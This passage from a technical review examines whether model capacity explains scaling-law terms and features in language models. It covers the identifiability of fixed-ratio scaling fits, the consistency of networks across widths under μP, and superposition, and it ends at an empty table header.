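Some sets of runs can't support any split, however carefully researchers fit them. Suppose that someone trains models of many sizes, each on 20 tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analysed this common design. If k now stands for the fixed ratio, then D = kN in every run, and the additive law becomes

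L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

Both terms now depend only on N. Each larger model also gets more text, so the two terms rise and fall together. If the exponents are equal, the terms merge into one:

L = E + ψ/N^α, where ψ = A + B/k^α

The runs can determine ψ, but many combinations of A and B give the same ψ. For example, if both exponents are 0.35 and the ratio is 20, ψ is about 1,201 for both the pair A = 500 and B = 2,000 and the pair A = 1,000 and B = 573. Both pairs predict the same loss for every run, but the parameter term makes up 42 per cent of the avoidable loss with the first pair and 83 per cent with the second. The pairs also imply different amounts of undertraining. For a model with 1 billion parameters, ten times as many tokens would lower the loss by 0.27 with the first pair and by only 0.08 with the second.

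Real exponents usually differ slightly, which in principle makes it possible to tell the terms apart. The ratio between the terms changes in proportion to N^ε, where ε is the gap between the exponents. With the gap of 0.06 in Hoffmann and colleagues' published fit, a fifteenfold increase in model size changes the ratio by only 18 per cent. The split has to be estimated from this small change alone, so small errors in the measured losses cause large errors in the estimates of A and B.

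Kricheli and colleagues measure the problem with a condition number, which compares how firmly the data determine the best-determined and worst-determined combinations of A and B and is ideally 1. They prove that for runs at a single ratio it grows as 1/ε², where ε is the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap quadruples it. For their own range of model sizes it was between 1,000 and 10,000. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents are only 0.018 apart, which would raise it about elevenfold. Nearly equal exponents balance the two terms in a compute-optimal model, but they also make the terms hard to separate in a series of such models.

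Kricheli and colleagues tested how much the design matters by training about 1,900 models with between 5 and 77 million parameters. One design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other was a grid of 10 model sizes and 12 amounts of text, so that size and text varied independently. They fitted four scaling laws to the runs from each design, on five text collections, and used them to predict the losses of held-out runs. The grid gave the smaller error in 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons.

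That figure overstates the practical gain. The 1,500 comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same training runs with different random starting points for the fit. The losing design had 12 ratios, but the proof that a grid predicts better covers only a single ratio. When the researchers compared equal numbers of runs, using designs whose ratios were too close together by their own test, the grid won 68.5 per cent of comparisons for the Chinchilla law. On runs published by other groups, some with over a billion parameters, it won only about half at the standard they recommend. The algebra holds at any size, but they haven't shown that a better design improves predictions much for models above 77 million parameters.

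Hoffmann and colleagues' runs don't have this problem, or at least not severely. Their ratios ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, which comfortably passes Kricheli and colleagues' test for spread. The main Cerebras-GPT models were all trained at 20 tokens per parameter, so the two terms can't be separated using those models alone. The final losses of the Pythia models aren't enough either, because the models were all trained on the same number of tokens, which makes the data term a constant that adds to the floor. For new experiments, Kricheli and colleagues suggest two well-separated ratios, such as 20 and 400, with a range of model sizes at each.

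### What the parameter term measures

Even with the right formula and well-chosen runs, the parameter term describes only how the loss depends on model size. Hoffmann and colleagues' capacity interpretation applies to perfectly trained networks, and none of their runs came close to perfect training. The term estimates the loss that would remain after unlimited training with the same recipe. A better recipe might remove some of that loss, in which case part of the apparent shortage of parameters was an optimisation problem. Huang and colleagues accordingly treat their constants as valid for one architecture, dataset, tokenizer, optimiser and tuning method.

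Their main experiment also shows that a network can behave like a larger one without much more storage. They changed the Transformer so that the top layer's output for each token feeds into the input for the next. This adds only one matrix, but in the fitted law it has the same effect as about 14 per cent more parameters. That is partly a matter of definition, because they let the change affect only the law's parameter term. Still, the law predicted the difference between the two designs at a larger, held-out size to within 0.05 per cent of the loss. Adding ordinary parameters increases both storage and the computation applied to each token, and the parameter term doesn't separate their effects.

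Larger networks may also learn faster from the same text. The 206-million-parameter model gained more than the 27-million-parameter one when both received four times as many tokens. The small model may have been running out of capacity, or the large one may have been learning more from each token. Either would produce the negative ∂²L/∂N∂D that Videau and colleagues found.

Training the small model for much longer gives some support to the first explanation. Huang and colleagues trained it on its 10.9 billion tokens for four epochs, so it processed about 17 times as many tokens as the large model had in its shorter run. Its loss was still 2.597, compared with 2.469 for the large model. If the small model was only slower, it was more than 17 times slower. However, three of its four epochs repeated earlier text, and its loss was still falling.

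## Comparing networks of different widths as training goes on

A scaling law describes a network's loss, but most capacity explanations in interpretability are about structure. They usually attribute that structure to the network's limited width, the number of dimensions in its hidden state. The direct test is to train the same design at several widths on the same data and check whether the wider networks have the structure too. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of comparison on images and text in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. The Pythia models are less suitable because they differ in depth as well as width. Even when only the width differs, ordinary training settings can make wide and narrow networks learn features at different rates.

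### Learning features at the same rate

A neuron adds up the outputs of all the neurons in the layer below, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel, and their sum grows only as the square root of the width. Training then changes each weight in a direction that depends on its input, so the changes mostly reinforce one another and their sum grows in proportion to the width. For example, 1,024 terms of size 1 add up to about 32 if their signs are random, but to 1,024 if they all have the same sign. At the same learning rate, a training step can therefore change a network's features four times as much if the network is four times as wide.

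The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, corrects for this with rules for how the starting weights and learning rates should vary with width. With the Adam optimiser, quadrupling the width means dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by four. One step should then change each feature by about the same amount at any width. Developers mainly use μP to tune settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one, as Dey and colleagues did for some of the Cerebras-GPT models.

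Under another scheme, the neural tangent parameterisation, each feature changes less as the network gets wider, in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. Features change a tenth as much in a network a hundred times as wide, and not at all in an infinitely wide one. A feature might therefore appear in the narrow networks but not in the wide ones because the wide ones had hardly learned any features, and you might wrongly conclude that they had enough room to do without it.

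Vyas and colleagues trained image networks under both the neural tangent scheme and μP, with settings that made the two versions identical at width 128. Wider networks learned more slowly and did worse under the neural tangent scheme, but learned slightly faster under μP. With standard settings and a single learning rate, their widest language networks failed to learn because the rate was too high for them. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that any scheme can be set to match another at one chosen width, so the choice of parameterisation affects only how networks of different widths relate to one another.

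### The experiment of Vyas and colleagues

Vyas and colleagues mainly studied online training, meaning one epoch or close to it, because memorisation would add differences between networks of different widths.

| Task | Network | Training | Width needed for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (small generated images) | ResNet-18 | one pass over 5 million images | about 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-18 | four passes, with heavy random alterations to the images | about 512 |
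| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | four-layer transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

In the image networks, width is the number of channels in a layer. The Wikitext networks learned to fill in masked words. Vyas and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style transformers on 2.5 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, but lacked the compute to study them in the same detail.

They compared the networks' losses throughout training. Because two networks can have the same loss and make different mistakes, they also compared the scores that networks gave to the correct answer on individual test items. To compare what the networks had learned internally, they used feature kernels, which record how similar a layer's activations are for each pair of inputs. For the transformers, they compared attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on each of the others. They counted a property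 as consistent if the differences between successive widths became smaller and smaller as width grew.

On CIFAR-5m, the wider networks agreed in both their losses and their predictions on single images throughout training. On ImageNet and both text collections, all but the narrowest networks agreed early on. The narrower ones then fell behind in order of width, so the width needed for agreement grew with training time. A gap that starts near zero and then widens fits the coupled scaling laws better than the additive one. Kernels and attention matrices also came closer to those of the widest network as width increased.

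One pass over Wikitext-103 is only about 100 million tokens. A four-layer transformer of width 4,000 has about 770 million parameters excluding embeddings, so it was trained on about 0.13 tokens per parameter. A network of width 1,000 was trained on about 2 tokens per parameter, and Vyas and colleagues estimate that it was already too narrow to agree with the widest networks at the end of the pass. Width can evidently affect the loss of a model that is still badly undertrained, although a shortage of data is probably the larger problem.

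The Pythia models were trained on about 3,000 times as much text as the networks in the Wikitext runs. Those runs don't show how wide a network would have to be to stay in agreement for that long.

### Whether μP works late in training

The networks began to differ late in training, which is also when μP's assumptions may fail. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested these assumptions in Llama-style language models, including one with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. μP assumes that weight updates affect a layer's output much more strongly than existing weights of the same total size, and that this difference grows with width. The difference was present at the start of training but soon disappeared at every width, so the wider networks no longer needed smaller updates.

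Later in training, the results depended on weight decay. In the common version of AdamW, the size of an update relative to the weights eventually settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. A network 16 times as wide gets a sixteenth of the learning rate under μP, so with the same λ its relative updates become a quarter as large. Its features then change more slowly than those of the narrow network, for reasons unrelated to capacity. Multiplying λ by 16 keeps ηλ fixed. With this correction, Kosson and colleagues found that features changed at similar rates across widths.

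This probably doesn't explain Vyas and colleagues' text results. They report no weight decay for the Wikitext runs, and Kosson and colleagues found that relative updates also end up similar across widths without decay. But it would affect a longer replication with modern settings. The optimiser matters too. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that with two newer optimisers, AdaMuon and some versions of Shampoo, features changed less in wider networks late in training, and the best learning rate rose with width.

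### Variance and the bias of narrow width

A narrow network can fall behind a wider one for two reasons: its predictions vary more with its random starting weights, and it may make errors that don't depend on those weights. Vyas and colleagues separated the two by training several networks of each width from different starting weights and averaging their output scores, which is known as ensembling. This removes most of the variation due to starting weights, called the variance. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging four networks cuts the variance to a quarter. On ImageNet, averaging more than three made almost no further difference.

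An ensemble of narrow networks did worse than a single wide one. Vyas and colleagues use "bias of narrower width" to mean the difference between a large ensemble of narrow networks and one infinitely wide network. In the online runs, this bias was much larger than the variance at narrow widths, and it was larger for harder tasks.

Only the bias is a good candidate for a capacity explanation. If a structure appears in one narrow network but not in another of the same width, the explanation has to include the starting weights as well as the width. The smallest language models seem particularly prone to such differences. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) tracked how closely the predictions of Pythia models trained from different random seeds agreed. The predictions became more alike until about step 256, then less alike until about step 2,000.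 Those of larger models later converged again, but those of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began, even after thousands of tokens per parameter.

Ensembling helps much more when networks train on the same data repeatedly. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained language models for many epochs on 100 million tokens of web text. An ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, for the same compute. Vyas and colleagues found that some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones after repeated training on images with many false labels. A comparison of widths on repeated data may therefore reflect overfitting more than room for features.

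The amount of distinct data also matters. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, trained small networks to fit polynomials and looked for the dataset size at which starting weights accounted for half of the test error. That size grew roughly as the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width doubled it. Networks that changed their features more needed more data to reach this point. The networks trained on each dataset until they fitted it exactly, so the result doesn't carry over directly to one-epoch training.

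### What agreement across widths can rule out

If a measurement settles on a fixed value as width grows, and a network of practical width has already reached that value, then a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain it, because an infinitely wide network can't be short of dimensions. Vyas and colleagues draw a similar conclusion when they suggest that infinitely wide networks may help explain induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. They didn't test this for induction heads.

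Finding the structure at every width doesn't rule out a capacity explanation, because all the networks may be too narrow. When Liu and colleagues' toy network kept nearly all its features, the features overlapped at every width because the network always had too few dimensions. The amount of overlap is more informative. The cosine between two random directions in N dimensions is typically about 1/√N, or 0.32 in 10 dimensions and 0.1 in 100. If overlap falls in this way as networks widen, it depends on width, even though every network in the comparison has some.

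The kernels that Vyas and colleagues compared can also be identical for networks that arrange single features differently. A layer with two neurons could represent two features as (1, 0) and (0, 1), with one neuron for each, or as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with both neurons used for each feature. The similarities between inputs are the same either way, so the feature kernel is the same. Agreement between kernels therefore can't explain why the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases.

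A more direct test would measure the share of neurons that respond to both of two unrelated phrases at each width. In the theory of very wide μP networks, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, so this share should approach a fixed value as width grows. If that value were well above zero, some neurons would respond to both phrases even with unlimited width, and crowding could not be the whole explanation. Vyas and colleagues found that the overall distribution of activations was similar across widths, but that doesn't show whether the same neurons respond to both phrases.

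### A narrow network may only be slower

Differences that appear after the networks part are open to a capacity explanation, but a narrow network may simply need more time. Vyas and colleagues' own theory of the bias allows for this. They first analysed networks whose features barely change, where training breaks the task into independent components and learns each at its own rate:

L(t) = Σ c_k² · e^(−2λ_k t)

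Here t is training time, c_k² is the share of the task in component k, and λ_k sets how fast the network learns that component. The rates hardly changed with width, but in narrower networks more of the task fell into components with low rates.

To illustrate the effect on the loss, suppose a task has two components, with rates of 1 and 0.1, and the slow one makes up 10 per cent of the task for a wide network and 20 per cent for a narrow one.

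| Training time | Loss, wide network | Loss, narrow network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.835 | 0.851 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| 8.5 | 0.018 | 0.037 |

The two networks' losses nearly match at first, but later the narrow network's loss is twice the wide one's. By time 8.5 the narrow network has reached the loss that the wide one had at time 5, and it would eventually learn everything, so the bias in this example is entirely a delay. Vyas and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trained CIFAR-5m networks, though they note that stronger feature learning can reduce the effect.

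*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) studies a closely related model, in which a network has access to only N random mixtures of a much larger set of features. This network learns more slowly than a wider one, and it can never learn the parts of the task that the mixtures leave out. Early in training, the gap in loss between it and an infinitely wide network shrinks as 1/N as N grows. Later in training, the gap shrinks with N at a rate that depends on the task. Vyas and colleagues' text and ImageNet runs are consistent with this, because their losses after one or two passes through the data followed power laws in width, with exponents that were well away from 1 and differed between tasks.

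*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studied which training examples contributed most to learning in six sizes of the Pythia language model. Several changes that happened in the middle of training for the larger models came later for the smaller ones. Comparing the models halfway through training could therefore make the smaller ones seem incapable of changes they had not yet reached. Comparing networks at equal loss, as well as at equal training time, would help to distinguish delayed learning from limited capacity.

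### Experiments since 2023

There appears to be no full replication at the scale of a modern language model. It would require training μP networks of several widths for a long time on fresh text, then comparing their predictions, kernels and attention as well as their loss. Several later experiments cover parts of this.

The closest study is *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025). They trained four-layer Llama-style models on Wikitext-103 under μP, at widths from 128 to 2,048. At each training step, they broke the fall in loss into contributions from different directions in each weight matrix, and added up the 60 largest contributions per matrix over the whole run. Their total accounted for most of the improvement and was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training.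 In a separate experiment on small images, the part shared across widths corresponded to easy examples, and the part that depended on width corresponded to hard ones.

If language models behave the same way, width probably doesn't explain structure that serves common, easily learned patterns, and is more likely to explain what happens to rare or difficult ones. The split was less clear with the Muon optimiser, which spread the improvement over many more directions. Ghosh and colleagues measured contributions to the loss, so they didn't show which structures each group of directions produced.

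Studies of existing models find considerable similarity across sizes. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports results for simple classifiers trained to read linguistic information from the models' internal states. The classifiers' scores rose and fell over training in almost the same way at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99. This correlation reflects the shapes of the curves but not their levels, so a small model could score much lower throughout. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared per-token attention profiles. Models of different sizes from the same family agreed at 0.89 on average, while models from different laboratories, with different data and tokenizers, agreed at 0.76. Size seems to affect these profiles less than the other differences between models do, but the profiles provide little information about how features share directions.

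All of Vyas and colleagues' comparisons hold training time fixed while width grows. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and Qiu, Xiao and colleagues studied increasing model size and training time together in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025). They trained three-layer μP transformers of widths 768 to 2,048 on tokenized images and chess games, giving each its compute-optimal amount of training. They subtracted the estimated loss floor from each loss curve, then divided the result by its value at the end of the run. The rescaled curves were almost identical. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves for different sizes differed less for much of training than the curves from repeated runs of a single size.

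Under the additive scaling law, the parameter term makes up the same share of the avoidable loss in compute-optimal models of every size. Making a network wider therefore doesn't make it behave more like an infinitely wide one at the end of training if its training run lengthens at the compute-optimal rate. The wider network agrees with the infinite one for more steps, but it also trains for more steps.

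## Superposition: too many features or an effect of training

In superposition, a network's features overlap because it has more features than dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a mention of a particular person. Superposition is the best-known capacity explanation in interpretability, but much of the evidence for it comes from toy networks that researchers train until they stop improving. Developers rarely train large language models to that point.

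### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied whether a network can pass n feature values through a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recover them. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If x is the list of feature values, the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column W_i of W gives one feature's direction in the hidden state h. The transpose of W maps h back to the features. The biases b shift each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

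Without the ReLU, the best network gives one dimension to each of the m most important features and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, overlap becomes worthwhile if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. The smallest case has two features and one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8. The first output is 0.8, and the ReLU turns the second from −0.8 into zero, so both are right. Errors arise only when both features are active. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0.

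Suppose each of two features is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Leaving one out adds an average squared error of about 0.0033. Storing both in the same dimension adds only about 0.000033, because they are active together in only one of every 10,000 inputs. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, show that in general the benefit of storing one more feature is proportional to *p*, the probability that it is active, while the error from interference is proportional to *p*². If features are rare and independent, a network with fewer dimensions than features therefore has less error if some of its feature directions overlap than if all are at right angles. In this model, a fully trained network should have overlapping directions.

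The best arrangement of features depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues found that a network representing five features in two dimensions kept only the two most important when all five were always active. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

### Capacity as a share of a dimension

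Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others gets a share of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each of the five in a pentagon gets 2/5. The shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues call C_i the feature's capacity, a narrower sense of the word than what a whole network could represent.

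When the loss is lowest, a little more capacity would reduce it equally for every partly represented feature. A feature gets a whole dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that, and nothing if even the first bit would reduce it by less. Features share dimensions only if extra capacity brings diminishing returns. In the network that Scherlis and colleagues solved, whether returns diminish depends on the features' kurtosis, which is high when a variable is usually near zero but occasionally large. At a kurtosis of 3 or less (a normal distribution has exactly 3), each feature gets a whole dimension or none. Sparse features can share dimensions because their kurtosis is high.

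According to the capacity explanation, a network has a fixed width, and representing features with overlap makes the best use of it. This explains the structure of a real network only if training has brought the network close to that optimum.

### Toy networks finish their training

A shortage of data can't explain overlap in these toy networks, because researchers generate new examples at every step. Liu and colleagues trained their larger networks for 20,000 steps and checked that runs of up to 80,000 steps ended with the same loss. The original 2022 experiments assumed unlimited training data, according to a follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers. With a small fixed dataset, toy networks can use directions to represent individual training examples instead of features.

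The training procedure can still affect the result. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of adjusting weights, had trouble moving between geometric arrangements and often stopped at a worse one. For some very small networks, they trained 1,000 copies and showed the one with the lowest loss. A developer usually trains a large language model once and keeps whatever arrangement results.

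Elhage and colleagues also tracked features during training. Each feature's share of a dimension jumped between values, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped slightly at each jump. In one case, the network first learned a simple linear solution and only later moved to one that used the ReLU. They asked whether superposition appears early in training or only later, as fitting in more features becomes difficult, but left the question open.

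### The overlap that counting forces

"Too many features" can mean that some overlap is unavoidable because there are more feature directions than dimensions. It can also mean that the width determines how much the features overlap and which ones do. We can prove the first claim without knowing anything about training.

Take *n* vectors of length 1 in *m* dimensions, and write the cosine of every pair in an *n*-by-*n* table. The entries on the diagonal are all 1. Since the vectors lie in *m* dimensions, the table has at most *m* non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to *n*. Their squares therefore add up to at least *n*²/*m*, and this is also the sum of all the squared cosines. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

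mean squared cosine ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,000, the minimum mean squared cosine is 0.00023, while random directions have a mean of 1/*m*, or 0.00025. Training from a random start can therefore lower the mean by at most 8 per cent, regardless of the amount of text. By Scherlis and colleagues' measure, 50,000 random vectors take up about 3,700 of the 4,000 dimensions, so a network can use nearly all its dimensions before training.

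Developers trained the 66-billion-parameter OPT model on fewer than five tokens per parameter. If the average overlap of the model's output vectors is near 1/*m*, as Liu and colleagues' measurements roughly indicate, training on more text could have lowered that average only slightly, though it might still have changed which tokens overlap.

Arrangements of features with the same mean squared cosine can produce different errors. For example, four features in two dimensions can form two opposite pairs at right angles to each other, or they can point at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The mean squared cosine is 1/3 in both cases, which is the minimum. The opposite pairs cause no errors when only one feature is active, because the ReLU removes the negative signal. In the other arrangement, a feature active at 1 produces a false signal of about 0.71 for a neighbour, unless a bias suppresses it. Training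 can therefore reduce errors substantially even when the average can't fall any further.

Counting is also less decisive for the features inside a network, because a network needs an output vector for every token in its vocabulary but doesn't have to represent every property of text. Guo and colleagues cite studies that extracted millions of feature directions from the hidden layers of language models, which have only a few thousand dimensions. The studies used dictionary learning, which describes each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. But researchers choose the size of that set, so the number of directions they find isn't a direct count of the features.

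### How many features a given width can hold

Guo and colleagues trained toy networks of many widths on 10,000 features, all equally common, with about 50 active in each input. In narrow networks, the features split into a group that the network represented and a group that it almost entirely ignored, even though nothing distinguished them beforehand. The number represented was always larger than the width. It rose as the networks got wider until every feature had a vector, at a critical width that grows roughly as

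m* ∼ E ln(n/E)

Here *E* is the average number of features active at once, and the formula leaves out a constant factor. In this experiment E ln(n/E) is about 265. Doubling the total number of features would raise it to 300, and doubling the number active at once would raise it to 460. Whether a network has room for its features therefore depends much more on how many are active at once than on how many exist.

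The formula comes from comparing the loss from leaving a feature out with the loss from the interference caused by storing it. The first is the same at any width, while the second grows with the number of active features and shrinks with width. The two are similar at the critical width. When some features were more common than others, narrow networks dropped the rarest first and gave the most common ones more room.

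This is good evidence that width can set the amount of overlap, at least when features are independent and training has finished. Guo and colleagues also cite a result closer to real models. Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that, below a critical width of the same form, the loss stopped falling at a floor, which they attributed to missing features.

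### Loss in inverse proportion to width

Liu and colleagues used a similar toy model to predict how the loss depends on the width, *m*. They made the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature proportional to 1/*i*^α, and used weight decay to control how many features a network represented. In what they call weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features, and the loss comes from those it leaves out. If α is above 1 and the network stores about as many features as it has dimensions, the loss falls as 1/*m*^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent.

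In strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. Interference depends on squared overlaps, which shrink as 1/*m*, where *m* is the width, so doubling the width halves the loss. This scaling held for a wide range of feature frequencies. When frequencies fell steeply, with α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/*m*.

Networks of the same width ended up in different regimes depending on weight decay, so width alone doesn't determine how many features a network represents.

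Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They treated each token as a feature and its output vector as the feature's direction. Every token had a vector of non-zero length, so they classified the models as being in strong superposition. Mean squared overlaps between the vectors roughly followed 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width, though the measurements were noisy. They also fitted the losses on four text collections, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and collection. The part of the loss that depended on width fell as 1/*m*^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. From the Chinchilla scaling law they inferred α = 0.88 ± 0.06.

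An untrained network would pass the first two tests, because its random output vectors also have non-zero lengths and their squared overlaps average 1/*m*. We can't use these results to determine whether too few dimensions, too little training text or the starting weights produced the arrangement. The loss is better evidence, since widening an untrained network doesn't improve its predictions of text.

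Even so, the wider models in each family also had more parameters and usually more layers. Superposition also isn't the only possible source of a 1/*m* law. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parameters serve the same function with independent noise, so averaging over more of them reduces the error. Their figure for Chinchilla is uncertain too, because it relies on the scaling law's parameter exponent, and estimates of that exponent depend heavily on how researchers count the parameters of small models.

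Liu and colleagues say they did not study why language models are in the strong regime, or how the loss depends on the amount of data or the number of training steps. They suggest that the usual training loss may favour strong superposition, because the network can lower the probability of an unlikely token by giving it a vector that points away from the others. They also note that in a network of width *m*, about *m*²/2 vectors can have nearly equal, small overlaps. A width of about 320 would therefore be enough for 50,000 tokens. Language models are usually wider than that, so their token vectors aren't especially crowded, although they have to overlap.

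### Mixed neurons in networks with room to spare

A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. Superposition is one possible cause, but Lecomte and colleagues proposed another in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023). According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, they studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own direction. The random starting weights can still push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

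Features could easily end up sharing neurons by chance, even when neurons far outnumber features. Suppose that each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. On average, about five pairs of features share a neuron, and the chance that none do is only 0.6 per cent.

The network had plenty of neurons from the start, but widening it could make this kind of sharing look like the result of having too few. With 2,000 neurons, the average number of sharing pairs falls to about 2.5, and a capacity explanation also predicts a decrease. Changing the starting weights would be a better test. If different pairs of features then share neurons, chance probably played a part.

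In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), some networks started with negative biases, which make neurons less likely to activate. Others started with biases averaging zero and were trained with a penalty on neuron activity. The networks with negative starting biases had about as few mixed neurons as the best penalized networks, and a lower loss. When the penalty was too weak, more neurons were mixed. The negative biases changed only the starting point of training, so the paper attributes their effect to path-dependence, meaning that the result of training depends on where it starts.

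Another argument is that mixed solutions greatly outnumber clean ones. Scherlis and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles but rotated relative to the neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features. Elhage and colleagues point out that in the basic toy model, rotating every feature's direction by the same amount leaves the outputs unchanged. In two dimensions there are infinitely many such rotations, but only quarter turns line the features up with the neurons. If a network starts at random and nothing favors those rotations, it will almost certainly end up with mixed neurons, even if none of its features overlap.

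An activation function such as ReLU acts separately on most neurons in a language model, which favors representing one feature per neuron. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy network, many neurons represented a single feature if features were common, but more neurons represented several as features became rarer. The argument from the number of features is therefore stronger for the hidden state passed between layers, which has no preferred axes, than for the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

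Any of these causes could produce their "social security" neurons. To establish superposition, as the survey explains, researchers would have to show that the features' directions aren't at right angles and that a stated method can recover more features than there are dimensions. A list of the phrases that activate each neuron isn't evidence of either condition.

### Katta's argument from network shape

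Katta (2024) argues in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* that superposition can't be a complete theory of how networks represent features if networks with equal performance learn the same features. The argument starts from Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a transformer's loss depends mostly on its number of parameters and hardly at all on its shape. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, so a network twice as wide needs only about a quarter as many layers to have the same number of parameters.

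The next table applies Katta's argument to two invented networks. Both represent 4.8 million features, spread evenly over their layers.

| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Layers | 48 | 12 |
| Width² × layers | 48 million | 48 million |
| Features per layer | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Features per dimension | 100 | 200 |

The wide network has to pack its features twice as tightly. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements, limits the number of features per dimension to about 1/(*p* ln(1/*p*)), up to a constant factor, where *p* is the fraction of the time each feature is active. Katta treats this limit as the actual number of features per dimension, so the features in the wide network would have to be active less often. But how often a feature is active depends on the text, and both networks were trained on the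 same text.

The contradiction disappears if the narrow network represents fewer features than it could. Guo and colleagues' toy networks show that this is possible, and their critical width has the same form as the limit Katta uses. Above that width, every feature has a vector, so doubling the width halves the number of features per dimension even though the features are just as sparse. An undertrained language model is especially likely to have room for more features, since it may not have learned the rarer ones yet.

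The other premises are also open to doubt. Two networks with equal average loss may have learned different things. A transformer's hidden state carries information from layer to layer, so the same feature can take up space in many layers. Dividing the total number of features by the number of layers would then undercount the features in each layer.

Kaplan and colleagues' finding also complicates the 1/*m* law. If the loss came only from overlap, doubling the width would lower it even with the number of parameters held fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that having too few layers adds a separate loss. A wider network with the same number of parameters would then have less overlap but fewer layers, and the two effects could roughly cancel. Their 2025 paper does not settle how fast the loss falls with depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues took up that question in *Inverse Depth Scaling from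 Most Layers Being Similar* (2026).

### Superposition and the speed of learning

Overlap may also affect how fast a network learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed one, using 1,024 features and fresh data throughout. In one set of runs, every feature had its own dimension, while in another, a random matrix compressed the features into fewer dimensions before they reached the part of the network that learned.

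When the network had a dimension for each feature, it learned the features one after another, starting with the most common. The loss fell as a power of training time, with an exponent that depended on how quickly feature frequencies declined. In one case, the theory gave an exponent of 0.09, so training ten times as long would lower the loss by only about 19 per cent. When features overlapped, the network learned common and rare ones in parallel. The exponent was close to 1 for all the feature frequencies tested, so training ten times as long would remove about 90 per cent of the part of the loss that was still falling. The network's width limited the loss only late in training.

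If something similar happens in language models, overlap could help a network whose training stops early, well before its width becomes the main limit. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that networks develop overlap for this reason, because the random matrix was fixed during training. The comparison is also uneven, since only the networks with overlapping features had biases and a ReLU at the output. The exponent of about 1 appeared only with these additions, so some of the faster learning may come from them rather than from the overlap.

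### What longer training should change

The average overlap of token vectors is a poor test of these explanations because it is already close to its minimum before training begins. Other measurements should respond differently to extended training on fresh text.

| Measurement | If room is short | If text is short | If chance and settings are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
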